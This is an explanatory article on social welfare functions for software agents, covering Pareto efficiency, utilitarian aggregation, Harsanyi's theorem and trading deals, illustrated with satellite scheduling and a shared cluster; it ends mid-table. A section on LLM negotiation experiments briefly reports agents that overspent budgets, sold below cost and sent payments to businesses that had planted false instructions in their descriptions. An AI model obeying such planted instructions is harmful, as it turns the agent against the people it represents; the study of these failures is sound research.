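# Social welfare functions for software agents: efficiency, fairness and where the utilities come from

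## What it means for software agents to choose as a group

A social welfare function is a rule that ranks or scores a group's possible outcomes by how well each member does under them. Economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century to judge policies that help some people and hurt others. Computer scientists later applied it to software agents, which are programs that choose actions by their own criteria, often on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). These programs trade goods, arrange meetings and share expensive equipment. Their principals want different things, so the group needs a rule for combining those wishes into one choice.

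### Deciding together and deciding for others

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied one case of joint decision in which several parties share an earth-observation satellite. France, Italy and Spain co-funded Pléiades, a pair of satellites launched in 2011 and 2012 that can photograph any point on the globe daily. *Fair Sharing of Earth Observing Satellite Resources* (Lemaître, 2015) describes the planning problem, which Lemaître's team at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA studied for the French space agency from 2001 to 2004. Every eight hours, planners choose the pictures to take over the next eight. There are hundreds of feasible pictures a day, many of which physically exclude one another. The three countries paid unequal amounts, and a plan should give each a return in proportion to what it paid while leaving little capacity idle.

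Those two aims conflict because a picture has value only for the country that asked for it. In *Exploiting a Common Property Resource Under a Fairness Constraint*, Lemaître, Verfaillie and Bataille (1999) had already proposed three methods for handling this conflict in an earlier version of the problem: one puts fairness first, another puts efficiency first, and the third computes a set of compromises for people to look over.

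The conflict persists with newer satellites. In *A queue-based approach for fine-tuning the efficiency-fairness tradeoff in distributed satellite scheduling*, Krigman, Grinshpoun and Dery (2026) simulated ten users competing for three satellites, each with room for 20 observations. In general, the scheduling methods that collected more total reward spread it less evenly among the users. But when the simulation drew the rewards from a uniform distribution, one of the paper's new methods collected more than an older compromise method and was just as fair. An apparent conflict between efficiency and fairness can therefore be partly due to a weak algorithm, and only the rest requires a judgement about who should gain.

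In the other situation, a single agent makes a decision that affects many others. An example is an auctioneer program that collects bids and allocates the goods. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) compares this centralised procedure with a distributed one, in which the final allocation emerges from a series of small deals among the agents. A central decider needs only simple communication, and good algorithms exist for it. But the agents have to find a decider that they all trust and that has enough computing power, and as Krigman and colleagues point out, owners may not want to give confidential plans to a single authority.

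An agent in a negotiation can also refuse a deal that harms its principal, but the people affected by a single agent's decision may have no veto, and the agent may never have asked them what they want.

### Utility functions, profiles and Pareto improvements

A utility function gives each outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent or its principal prefers. *Social Choice and Welfare* (Endriss, 2006), a lecture for a university course on multiagent systems, gives an example in which Ann and Bob must divide a piano, a vase, a carpet and a lawn-mower. Ann wants only the piano, so her utility is 10 for any bundle that contains it and 0 for any other. Bob's utility is 5 for each item he receives.

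Suppose Ann takes the piano and the vase and Bob takes the rest. The utility profile, which lists one utility per agent, is then (10, 10). If Ann gives Bob the vase, the profile becomes (10, 15). This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. No further Pareto improvement is possible, so the new division is Pareto optimal, or efficient. Endriss chose this example because the equal division is the inefficient one. Giving Bob all four items, with a profile of (0, 20), is also efficient.

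Nothing in the definition requires selfishness. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose work comes up again below, let individuals rank states of society by any standard they thought relevant, including how equal incomes are. Models of software agents are usually narrower. In Endriss and Maudet's *Welfare Engineering in Multiagent Systems* (2003), an agent's utility depends only on the resources that the agent itself holds. They keep this number separate from the test by which the agent accepts or refuses a deal:

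- a selfish agent accepts a deal only if its own utility rises;
- a selfish but cooperative agent also accepts deals that leave its utility unchanged;
- a "team worker" accepts whatever raises the total for its team.

Two agents with identical utility functions can respond differently to the same offer, so a designer cannot predict from the utility profile alone which deals the agents will accept.

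A social welfare function takes utility profiles as its input. Endriss distinguishes two forms. A social welfare ordering ranks any two profiles by how good they are for the group, with ties allowed. The ranking is consistent, meaning that if one profile is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. A collective utility function gives each profile a single score. These scores always produce an ordering, but some orderings cannot be reproduced by any scores, so the general definition needs the phrase "ranks or scores".

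Both forms depend only on the profile, so two outcomes with the same profile rank equally, regardless of how the agents reached them or who paid for the equipment. A designer who thinks such facts matter has to include them explicitly. Lemaître's team did this by assigning each country an entitlement, for example 25, 11 and 3.

### What the numbers mean

In the Ann and Bob example, the numbers are given. The standard way to give them a meaning comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s derived utilities from choices between lotteries. We assign utility 1 to an agent's best outcome and 0 to its worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the agent's preferences over lotteries meet certain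 consistency conditions, it will always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the choice of zero and unit on a temperature scale. If we replace the function u by v = a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, the expected utility of every lottery is multiplied by a and shifted by b. The lotteries keep their order, so the agent chooses exactly as before. According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, the function is unique once we fix a unit and a zero.

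Changing the scale doesn't affect comparisons of utility differences. If p was 0.6, the step from the worst outcome to the middle one is 1.5 times the step from the middle one to the best, on every permitted scale. But the ratio of two outcomes' utilities can change with the scale, so the claim that one outcome is twice as good as another would need a privileged zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that this takes a further argument about what a rational agent's preferences must contain.

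The freedom to choose a utility function's zero and unit is harmless when one agent acts alone, but it matters in a group. Each agent's function has its own zero and unit, so we can't tell from Ann's choices among lotteries whether her 10 is as much as Bob's 10. A claim that relates one agent's utility levels, gains or losses to another's is an interpersonal comparison, and it needs a basis other than the agents' separate choices. Lemaître's team settled the matter by convention, dividing each country's total by the largest total that country could have had if the planners had served it alone, so that every country's utility ran from 0 to 1. The Pléiades project accepted this convention, but it is still a decision about what to treat as equal, and a different convention could have favoured a different country.

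### From welfare economics to agent societies

The term "social welfare function" goes back to *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics*, a 1938 article that Abram Bergson published under the name Burk. It treats welfare as a function of the economic state of the whole community, and society's aim is to reach the highest value that its resources and technology allow. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, this made clear that schools of thought that disagreed mainly about the ideal distribution shared most of the conditions for a maximum. Just over four decades later, in *Bergsonian welfare economics*, Samuelson dated the birth of the modern subject to Bergson's article and admitted that he could make no coherent sense of the earlier literature. Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and the book that followed in 1951, asked the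 prior question of how a society gets from its members' conflicting rankings to one ranking for all. His "social welfare function" is any rule that does this for each possible set of individual rankings. This sense is narrower than Bergson's or the general one because the rule takes only rankings as input. Arrow proved that no such rule meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.

Computer scientists came to the subject through negotiation. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) dealt with machines that different companies program for different ends. No single designer controls all the agents, but the companies can agree on the rules under which their machines bargain. According to Endriss and colleagues, most of this literature assumed that a good outcome for the group is one with a high average utility. Endriss and Maudet objected to this assumption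 in 2003 and proposed "welfare engineering", in which the designer first picks a notion of social welfare that suits the application. The designer then looks for simple tests that agents can apply to each deal so that the deals together lead to the best outcome by that notion.

To show why the choice is open, Endriss and Maudet borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked what society people would choose if they did not know what position they would hold in it. He argued that behind this "veil of ignorance" they would choose one that protects its worst-off members. Endriss and Maudet take no side on that conclusion, but they similarly ask which principles you would accept for an artificial society if you were about to send an agent into it to negotiate for you. The experiment is very abstract for human societies, but it is practical for an owner who has to live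 with whatever the agent agrees to.

They answer that the right rule depends on what the society is for. On a jointly funded satellite, each owner should get a fair share, so a rule that puts the worst-off agent first may suit best. Agents that meet on an internet marketplace have no obligations to each other, so the designer may require only that outcomes be Pareto optimal. They also describe a designer who launches several agents with the same goal and needs only one of them to reach it, a case they took up again in *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering* (2005). This designer could reasonably judge the society by its most successful member, a standard few people would accept for human beings.

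The satellite example did not work out as they expected. Lemaître's team offered the Pléiades project an egalitarian formula that allowed for unequal contributions by dividing each country's utility by its entitlement. The project rejected egalitarian sharing as too favourable to the countries with smaller entitlements and adopted a weighted sum instead. One case proves little about what owners in general would accept, but it does show how Rawls's question differs from its software version. Rawls's people choose without knowing their own position, whereas the three countries knew what they had paid. An owner who sends out an agent also usually knows a good deal about what it holds and wants, and can favour the principle that suits it. Endriss and colleagues call the choice of a welfare notion for software agents a "technical design decision", but for Pléiades it also depended on what the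 paying parties would agree to.

### Five plans for a shared cluster

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose agents A, B and C act for three research groups that share a computing cluster, and they must pick one of five plans for using it. Assume for now that the groups have agreed on a common scale, so that a utility of 2 for B counts as much as a utility of 2 for C.

| Plan | Utility for A | Utility for B | Utility for C |
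|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan 2 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Plan 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Sensible rules can select different plans for the three agents. The least demanding requirement is Pareto efficiency, which leaves open which efficient plan they adopt. The utilitarian rule chooses the outcome with the largest sum of utilities. The leximin rule chooses the outcome that is best for the worst-off agent, breaking ties by the second worst-off, and so on. The Nash product rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of utilities, each measured from a stated zero point, usually the disagreement point (the utilities the agents get if they reach no agreement). Ranking rules, such as voting, use only each agent's order of preference, not the size of the utilities.

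## Pareto efficiency alone, and why it permits unfair distributions

The least demanding rule for a group is to carry out Pareto improvements until none remain and then accept whatever division results. This suits software agents in some respects, but a very unequal outcome can be just as efficient as an equal one, and someone who cares only about efficiency has no reason to prefer one to the other.

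### The case for stopping at efficiency

The rule needs no interpersonal comparison. To find out whether a change is a Pareto improvement, we check for each agent separately whether its utility falls, stays the same or rises. Changing the zero or unit of an agent's utility scale doesn't affect the answer, and nobody has to decide whether a gain of 2 for B outweighs a loss of 3 for C.

Economists cared a great deal about whether one person's satisfaction can be compared with another's after Lionel Robbins published *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* in 1932. Robbins argued that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so an economist who compares them is adding a value judgement. Recommending Pareto improvements is also a value judgement, but few people object to a change that harms nobody.

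The rule also respects consent. In *Cardinal Welfarism*, Moulin describes a Pareto improvement as a move by unanimous consent, because everyone agrees to a change that does not lower their own utility. An owner who sends an agent into a market on these terms can't end up worse off than by staying out, as long as the agent judges the owner's interests correctly. This is the appeal of Endriss and Maudet's suggestion for internet marketplaces, but they wrote "at least" Pareto optimal, and by 2006 Endriss and colleagues preferred the sum of utilities for the same kind of application because it reflects the total profit. Efficiency alone is therefore only one option even for internet trading, the rule's most natural application.

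### How separate deals add up to an efficient allocation

Endriss and colleagues prove that agents can reach an efficient outcome without a central planner, in a model with finitely many agents and finitely many resources that nobody can split or share. An allocation assigns every resource to exactly one agent. A deal is any move from one allocation to another, and it may involve any number of agents and resources. A deal is "cooperatively rational" if it is a Pareto improvement.

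Their theorem is that any sequence of cooperatively rational deals eventually ends in a Pareto optimal allocation. The proof has two steps:

- **Trading must stop.** Each deal raises the sum of utilities, because someone gains and nobody loses. The agents can therefore never return to an allocation they have left, and there are only finitely many allocations. With three agents and ten resources, for example, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.
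- **It can't stop too early.** Suppose trading stopped at an allocation that was not Pareto optimal. Then some other allocation would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Moving straight to it would be a cooperatively rational deal, so the agents would still have a deal to make.

This proof uses the sum of utilities only to track progress. The sum rises at every step whatever zero and unit we choose for each agent's utility, so the proof doesn't require comparing utilities between agents.

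Because the theorem applies to any sequence of good deals, agents can take them as they come up, without planning ahead, and no early deal can trap the group in an inefficient allocation. However, agents must be willing to accept deals that leave them neither better nor worse off. If every agent insisted on a strict gain, none would give away an item it had no use for, and trading could stop before the allocation was efficient.

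The drawback is that the agents may need very complicated deals. Suppose A holds item 1 and wants item 2, B holds item 2 and wants item 3, and C holds item 3 and wants item 1. Each agent gets utility 1 from the item it holds, 2 from the item it wants and 0 from the remaining one. If A and B swap, A gets the item it wants but B gets one that is worthless to it, so B refuses. Every other two-agent deal fails for a similar reason. Only a three-way exchange works, and it raises every agent's utility from 1 to 2.

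Endriss and colleagues show that this problem is general. If a deal does not split into two independent deals between separate groups of agents, there are utility functions and a starting allocation for which the agents cannot reach a Pareto optimal allocation without making that exact deal. This holds even if each agent only classes bundles as good or bad. A trading protocol that limits deals to two agents, or to one item at a time, therefore can't guarantee efficiency in general.

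Passing one item at a time is enough if each agent values each item at 0 or 1 and adds up the values. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees that a suitable deal exists, but the agents still have to find it, and strategic agents may hide how much they want the deal.

### What efficiency leaves open

Of the five plans for the shared cluster, Pareto efficiency excludes only Plan 4, because its profile of (9, 4, 3) gives every group less than Plan 3's (10, 6, 4). The other four are efficient. They include Plan 1, which gives A 22 and the others nothing, because any move away from it would leave A with less.

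The five plans form ten pairs, and the Pareto criterion ranks only one of them, Plan 3 against Plan 4. It doesn't rank Plan 1 above Plan 4, even though Plan 1 is efficient and Plan 4 is not, because moving from Plan 4 to Plan 1 would take 4 from B and 3 from C. An efficient outcome is therefore not necessarily better than every inefficient one.

Moulin describes efficiency as "orthogonal to distributive concerns". An allocation that uses all the available resources for one agent's benefit is typically Pareto efficient. How many allocations the efficiency test excludes depends on the problem. When agents want different things, it can exclude most of them, as it would in the three-way exchange. When agents divide a single good that they all want more of, it excludes none, because one agent can gain only if another loses. The test therefore gives no guidance in the disputes where the parties'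 interests are most opposed.

### Starting holdings decide where trade can end

Whether agents who bargain freely avoid Plan 1 depends on each agent's endowment, which is what it holds before any bargaining. In the smallest example Endriss and colleagues give, one agent values a resource at 4 and the other at 7. Both allocations are Pareto optimal, and whichever agent starts with the resource keeps it unless the other can pay for it (the next section covers such side payments).

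In a slightly larger example where the agents have something to trade, A and B divide two daytime slots and two night slots on a computer. A values each daytime slot at 3 and each night slot at 1, and B's values are the reverse. Each agent's utility is the sum of the values of its slots. The table lists the efficient profiles that cooperatively rational deals can reach from four starting points.

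| Starting holdings | Starting profile (A, B) | Efficient profiles within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A has both night slots, B has both daytime slots | (2, 2) | (3, 7), (6, 6), (7, 3) |
| A has both night slots and one daytime slot, B has one daytime slot | (5, 1) | (6, 6), (7, 3) |
| A has one night slot, B has the rest | (1, 5) | (3, 7), (6, 6) |
| A has all four slots | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |

In the last row B has nothing to offer, so nothing changes. In the other rows the endowments limit the possible outcomes, and bargaining determines which one the agents reach. In the second row, they reach (6, 6) if A gives up both night slots for B's daytime slot. But A might offer only one night slot for it. Accepting raises B's utility from 1 to 3, and the profile becomes (7, 3). That profile is also efficient, so B cannot propose a further deal that A would accept. Both agents consented to the trade,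 but B did so because refusing would have left it with a utility of 1.

The result of deals that everyone agrees to therefore depends on where each party started. If B's owner acquired very little because of earlier unfair treatment, everyone can agree to every later deal and the result can still be unfair.

### The welfare theorems

Economists have two theorems about how far markets can separate efficiency from distribution. In both, a competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand when everyone trades as they like and nobody is large enough to influence the prices.

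By the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto optimal. This requires that there is a market for everything people care about, so that no trade has unpriced effects on outsiders, and that people can always find some small change they would prefer. The theorem places no limit on inequality, so a trader who owns nearly everything at the start can still own nearly everything in equilibrium.

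The second welfare theorem states, roughly, that any Pareto optimal allocation can be a competitive equilibrium if a planner first redistributes what people own. The theorem also assumes convexity. In simple terms, a blend of two equally good bundles must be at least as good as either, and production must not require less input per unit as it grows. Indivisible resources, such as those in the negotiation model, don't satisfy this assumption, so designers of software agents can't simply assume the theorem applies.

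Where it does apply, the second theorem appears to let a government choose the distribution it wants, adjust endowments accordingly and leave the rest to trade. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, separate the policymaker's task into two questions: how to reach a Pareto optimal state, and which of those states to prefer. Markets can help with reaching one, but they do little to settle which is preferable.

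The adjustment, however, has to consist of lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments whose size does not depend on anything the person can change. A planner who wants to help people with low earning ability can't observe that ability directly, and people have a reason to understate it if asked. Taxing income instead causes inefficiency because some people will work less. Governments can rarely make the transfers that the theorem needs, so in practice they have to give up some efficiency to get a better distribution.

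A designer of software agents is sometimes in a better position because they can issue equal budgets before anyone trades. But choosing equal budgets needs a justification beyond Pareto efficiency. Taking a slot from A to give B a better start makes A worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Most real policies harm somebody, so a rule that required unanimous consent would block nearly all of them. In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a less strict test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question, which economists couldn't answer as economists.

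To apply the test to the cluster, suppose the groups can transfer utility one for one, perhaps through money. Moving from Plan 5, with (5, 5, 5), to Plan 1, with (22, 0, 0), gives A 17 more and takes 5 from each of B and C. A could make up both losses and still have 12, so the change passes. If A does compensate them, the result is (12, 5, 5), an ordinary Pareto improvement that needs no separate test. If A doesn't, B and C end up with nothing, even though the change passes the test.

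Hicks and others replied that policies hurt different people at different times, so a society that always applies the test will probably leave almost everyone better off in the long run. The argument is reasonable when gains and losses do shift among people, but it fails when the same people keep losing.

A policy change and its reversal can also both pass the test, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose policy X produces the profile (4, 1), and redistributing the goods available under X could turn this into (2, 3). Policy Y produces (1, 2), and redistributing the goods available under Y could turn this into (5, 1). The move from X to Y passes because (5, 1) is a Pareto improvement on (4, 1). The move back passes because (2, 3) is a Pareto improvement on (1, 2).

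In practice, analysts usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay. A poor person can't offer much to prevent even a serious harm, so the measure tends to favour richer people. The test was meant to avoid interpersonal comparisons, but adding up these amounts treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

### When agents of unequal strength trade for people

Language-model agents are programs that use a large language model to decide what to write and do. Recent experiments show who gains when these agents trade on people's behalf. For *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees to trade personal belongings and gave each a budget of $100. One of its Claude models interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Their agents then traded in the office messaging system without consulting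 them.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The participants didn't know about this difference. The real exchanges followed one of the Opus-only copies, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model, Opus, got better terms. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The same seller's agent sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and for $38 when it ran on Haiku. Bargaining was unequal even though budgets were equal, because a better agent works like an additional endowment.

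The Pareto criterion gives no grounds for objecting to the cheaper sale. Suppose the owner would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70. Either price then leaves both people better off than no sale, and choosing one price over the other only transfers $27 between them.

The participants didn't notice the difference either. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. So a lack of complaints is poor evidence that the gains were evenly shared. The sample was a small group of volunteers from one company, and Anthropic notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents also picked better opportunities.

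*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) found a similar advantage in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. It compared negotiations between DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, and three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1's negotiations against itself. Weak sellers received 9.5% less on average, while weak buyers paid only about 2% more. Even a small percentage can add up when a merchant with a strong model deals with thousands of customers whose models run on their phones. These customers would lose each time, so the long-run defence of hypothetical compensation fails in this case.

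However, model strength does not always predict who gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, if we ignore the cost of delay, captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. The division of that gain varied much more. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

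Within OpenAI's family, replacing the buyer's model with a weaker one reduced the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%, which fits the result from Project Deal. But Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models. Anthropic had compared just two models, both its own, so its experiment could not have revealed this. How patient each agent was told to be affected the division more than strength or provider did, and accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. An owner can therefore gain a larger share by choosing better settings, without increasing the total.

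### When the agent's consent is not the owner's

These experiments also test the assumption that an agent accepts only deals that are good for its principal. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Zhu and colleagues found that the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. A sale below cost makes the seller worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement even though both agents agreed. In Project Deal, an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

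*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses, such as restaurants and building contractors. A customer's utility was the value of an order that met all their requirements, minus the price. Two of the models came very close to the highest possible total utility for customers when the customer's agent received the three best matches directly, but results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves.

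Every model the team tested also strongly favoured the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and usually ignored the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a business could gain more by answering quickly than by offering better food or a lower price. Some models also sent all their payments to businesses that had planted false instructions in their descriptions. The study measures only what customers gained, so it doesn't show how customers and businesses shared the benefits. But it gives reason to doubt that a completed trade between agents is always a Pareto improvement for the people they represent.

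Having people approve each deal is one safeguard, but it may reduce the gains. In an experiment on multi-party negotiation, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared an AI adviser, a coach and a delegate that traded on the participant's behalf. Participants preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but total gains rose significantly only in groups with access to the delegate. The AI's proposals created more joint value than people's own in every condition, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored the AI's proposals.

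Other remedies would make the agents themselves more equal. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses providing everyone with a basic agent service, or issuing credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. The paper leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than the inequality we already have, and points out that agents could also help users against powerful online platforms. Either remedy could leave the owner of a strong agent worse off, so justifying it requires a view about fair distribution.

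## Maximising the sum of utilities

The utilitarian rule ranks plans that the Pareto criterion cannot compare. The sums for the cluster's Plans 1 to 5 are 22, 24, 20, 16 and 15, so the rule selects Plan 2, which gives A 20 and B and C 2 each. Compared with Plan 3, A gains 10, B loses 4 and C loses 2, for a net gain of 4. It makes no difference to the ranking that A was already the best off.

Early utilitarians gave little reason for adding utilities rather than combining them some other way. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act but never justified doing so. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi offered two arguments for summing. Computer scientists later added a practical one, based on the outcome of trade between self-interested agents.

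### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a group that must rank lotteries over outcomes, where everyone agrees on the probabilities. His theorem has three conditions:

- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function represents them.
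- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is indifferent too (Pareto indifference).

Under these conditions, the group's utility V for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities, plus a constant:

V(p) = c + w₁U₁(p) + w₂U₂(p) + … + wₙUₙ(p)

The weights are the same for every lottery. Pareto indifference alone allows some of them to be zero or negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, deliberately allows this so that a group can go against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, use a stronger condition, that the group must prefer p to q if somebody does and nobody prefers q to p. All the weights can then be positive.

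Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but other authors have since proved the theorem rigorously. The idea is that if two lotteries give every individual the same expected utility, everyone is indifferent between them, and so is the group. The group's utility therefore depends only on the individuals' expected utilities. If a coin, fair or biased, decides between two lotteries, each individual's expected utility is the average of its values for the two lotteries, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The same is true of the group's utility, because the group also follows expected utility theory. A function that preserves weighted averages can't curve, so the group's utility must be a constant plus a fixed multiple of each individual's utility.

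Maximising the sum of utilities rules out a preference for equality. Suppose one option gives two agents (5, 5) for certain, and another is a fair coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each agent expects 5 either way, so each is indifferent. The group must then be indifferent too, although the coin toss always leaves one agent with nothing.

### The weights

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but the choice of plan can depend on them. The table shows four sets of weights for the cluster, each of which leads to a different plan.

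| Weights for A, B, C | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 22 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 15 | Plan 2 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 66 | 64 | 40 | 34 | 25 | Plan 1 |
| 1, 3, 3 | 22 | 32 | 40 | 30 | 35 | Plan 3 |
| 1, 1, 7 | 22 | 36 | 44 | 34 | 45 | Plan 5 |

Every plan except Plan 4, which is inefficient, maximises the weighted sum of utilities under some set of positive weights. A group that accepts all of Harsanyi's conditions can therefore still choose any of the four efficient plans.

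Greaves accepts that this is a sound criticism of Harsanyi, who seemed to claim to have established the plain sum. We can always write the result as an unweighted sum by choosing each individual's unit so that their weight becomes 1, but then the choice of units determines how much each individual counts (a later section covers how the sum depends on units). Some later versions of the theorem add an anonymity axiom, under which it makes no difference which individual has which utility. This gives equal weights, but only once the group has a common scale. A group like the Pléiades partners, who adopted a weighted sum, has to base its weights on something else, such as what each party paid.

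### A chooser who might be anyone

Harsanyi's other argument does lead to equal weights. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) introduces it with a poor person who recommends an income distribution that heavily favours the poor. Nobody else can tell whether this person is being impartial. The doubt would disappear if the person didn't know their own income or anything else that might bias the recommendation.

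Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society, taking on that member's preferences as well as their position. If the observer follows expected utility theory, and adopts a given member's own ranking when comparing outcomes from that member's position, then the observer ranks social choices by the average of the members' utilities. When the population is fixed, this gives the same order as the sum. For the cluster, the averages are 8 for Plan 2, about 7.3 for Plan 1, about 6.7 for Plan 3 and 5 for Plan 5.

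The equal weights come from the equal probabilities, which rest on Laplace's principle of insufficient reason. Under this principle, we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Rawls, whose veil of ignorance creates a similar situation, rejected this principle and the use of probabilities altogether.

We can also reject Laplace's principle and keep probabilities, but then each observer may assign different ones. Mongin and Pivato point out that this produces as many welfare functions as there are possible observers, with no basis for choosing among them. We could instead defend equal probabilities as a moral commitment to equality, but the argument was meant to derive impartiality from ignorance with as few moral assumptions as possible.

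It's also unclear who is making the choice. An observer who gives up all their own preferences seems to give up their identity too, yet still has to judge whether being A under Plan 2 is better than being B under Plan 5. That is an interpersonal comparison, and the observer may not know enough about A and B to make it.

### Trade with side payments

The sum of utilities is a practical goal for designers of software agents because selfish agents can maximise it on their own if they can pay each other. Tuomas Sandholm proved this in 1998 for agents that exchange tasks to reduce their costs, and Endriss and colleagues applied the result to indivisible resources.

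In this model, an agent accepts a deal if it pays less than it gains in utility or receives more than it loses. Money and utility are on the same scale, and the payments add up to zero. Endriss and colleagues show that payments acceptable to everyone exist exactly when the deal raises the sum of utilities:

- If every agent in the deal gains more than it pays, the total gain is greater than the total of the payments, which is zero. So the sum rises.
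- If the sum rises, the agents can share the increase equally. Each pays its own gain minus an equal share of the total gain. If this amount is negative, the agent receives money.

Suppose the three cluster groups start with Plan 5 and consider moving to Plan 2. The sum rises from 15 to 24, so an equal share of the increase is 3 per group. A gains 15 and pays 12, while B and C each lose 3 and receive 6. After the payments, every group has the equivalent of 8.

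Any sequence of such deals must eventually reach the largest possible sum, for the same reason that trade without money ends in a Pareto optimal allocation.

Money also makes the final allocation independent of the starting holdings. In the earlier example with daytime and night slots, B had nothing to offer when A held all four slots, so the profile stayed at (8, 0). With money, B can buy both night slots, which are worth 6 to B and 2 to A. If the price is 4, A ends up with 10 and B with 2, including the payment. The slots go to whoever values them most from any starting point, but B has to pay for those it didn't start with. Any price between 2 and 6 would give the same sum.

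The agents may still need complicated deals. Endriss and colleagues give an example with two resources that agent 1 initially holds. Agent 1 values them at 2 and 3 separately and at 7 together. Agent 2 values them at 3 each and at 8 together. Agent 1 would lose 4 or 5 in value by selling one resource, and agent 2 would pay less than 3 for it, so no single sale can happen. But agent 2 can buy both for 7.5. If the value of every bundle is the sum of its resources' values, the agents can always reach the largest sum of utilities by moving one resource at a time.

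The agents don't need money if each of them also values every item at either 0 or 1. If one agent holds an item it values at 0 and another values that item at 1, the holder can give it away without losing utility, and the sum rises by 1. When no such gifts remain, every item that any agent values is held by an agent that values it, so the sum is as large as it can be. As with trade for Pareto efficiency, the agents must be willing to accept deals that leave their own utility unchanged.

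Outside this special case, the result depends on agents having enough money. An agent may need to pay almost as much as it gains from the whole process, and Endriss and colleagues doubt that designers can assume agents have that much when sharing out scarce resources. Agents may also understate how much they want a deal, which a later section covers. Even if neither problem arises, the agents maximise the sum of what they would pay, which favours richer owners, as the hypothetical compensation test does.

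### Does the theorem concern welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being, but Harsanyi's theorem is about von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These represent how a person ranks lotteries, and the theorem does not show that they also measure that person's well-being.

To see why this matters, suppose we had an independent measure of well-being, and that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was its square root. This would be the case if people were cautious about gambling with their well-being. Compare two policies for two people:

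| | Well-being | Sum of well-being | Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
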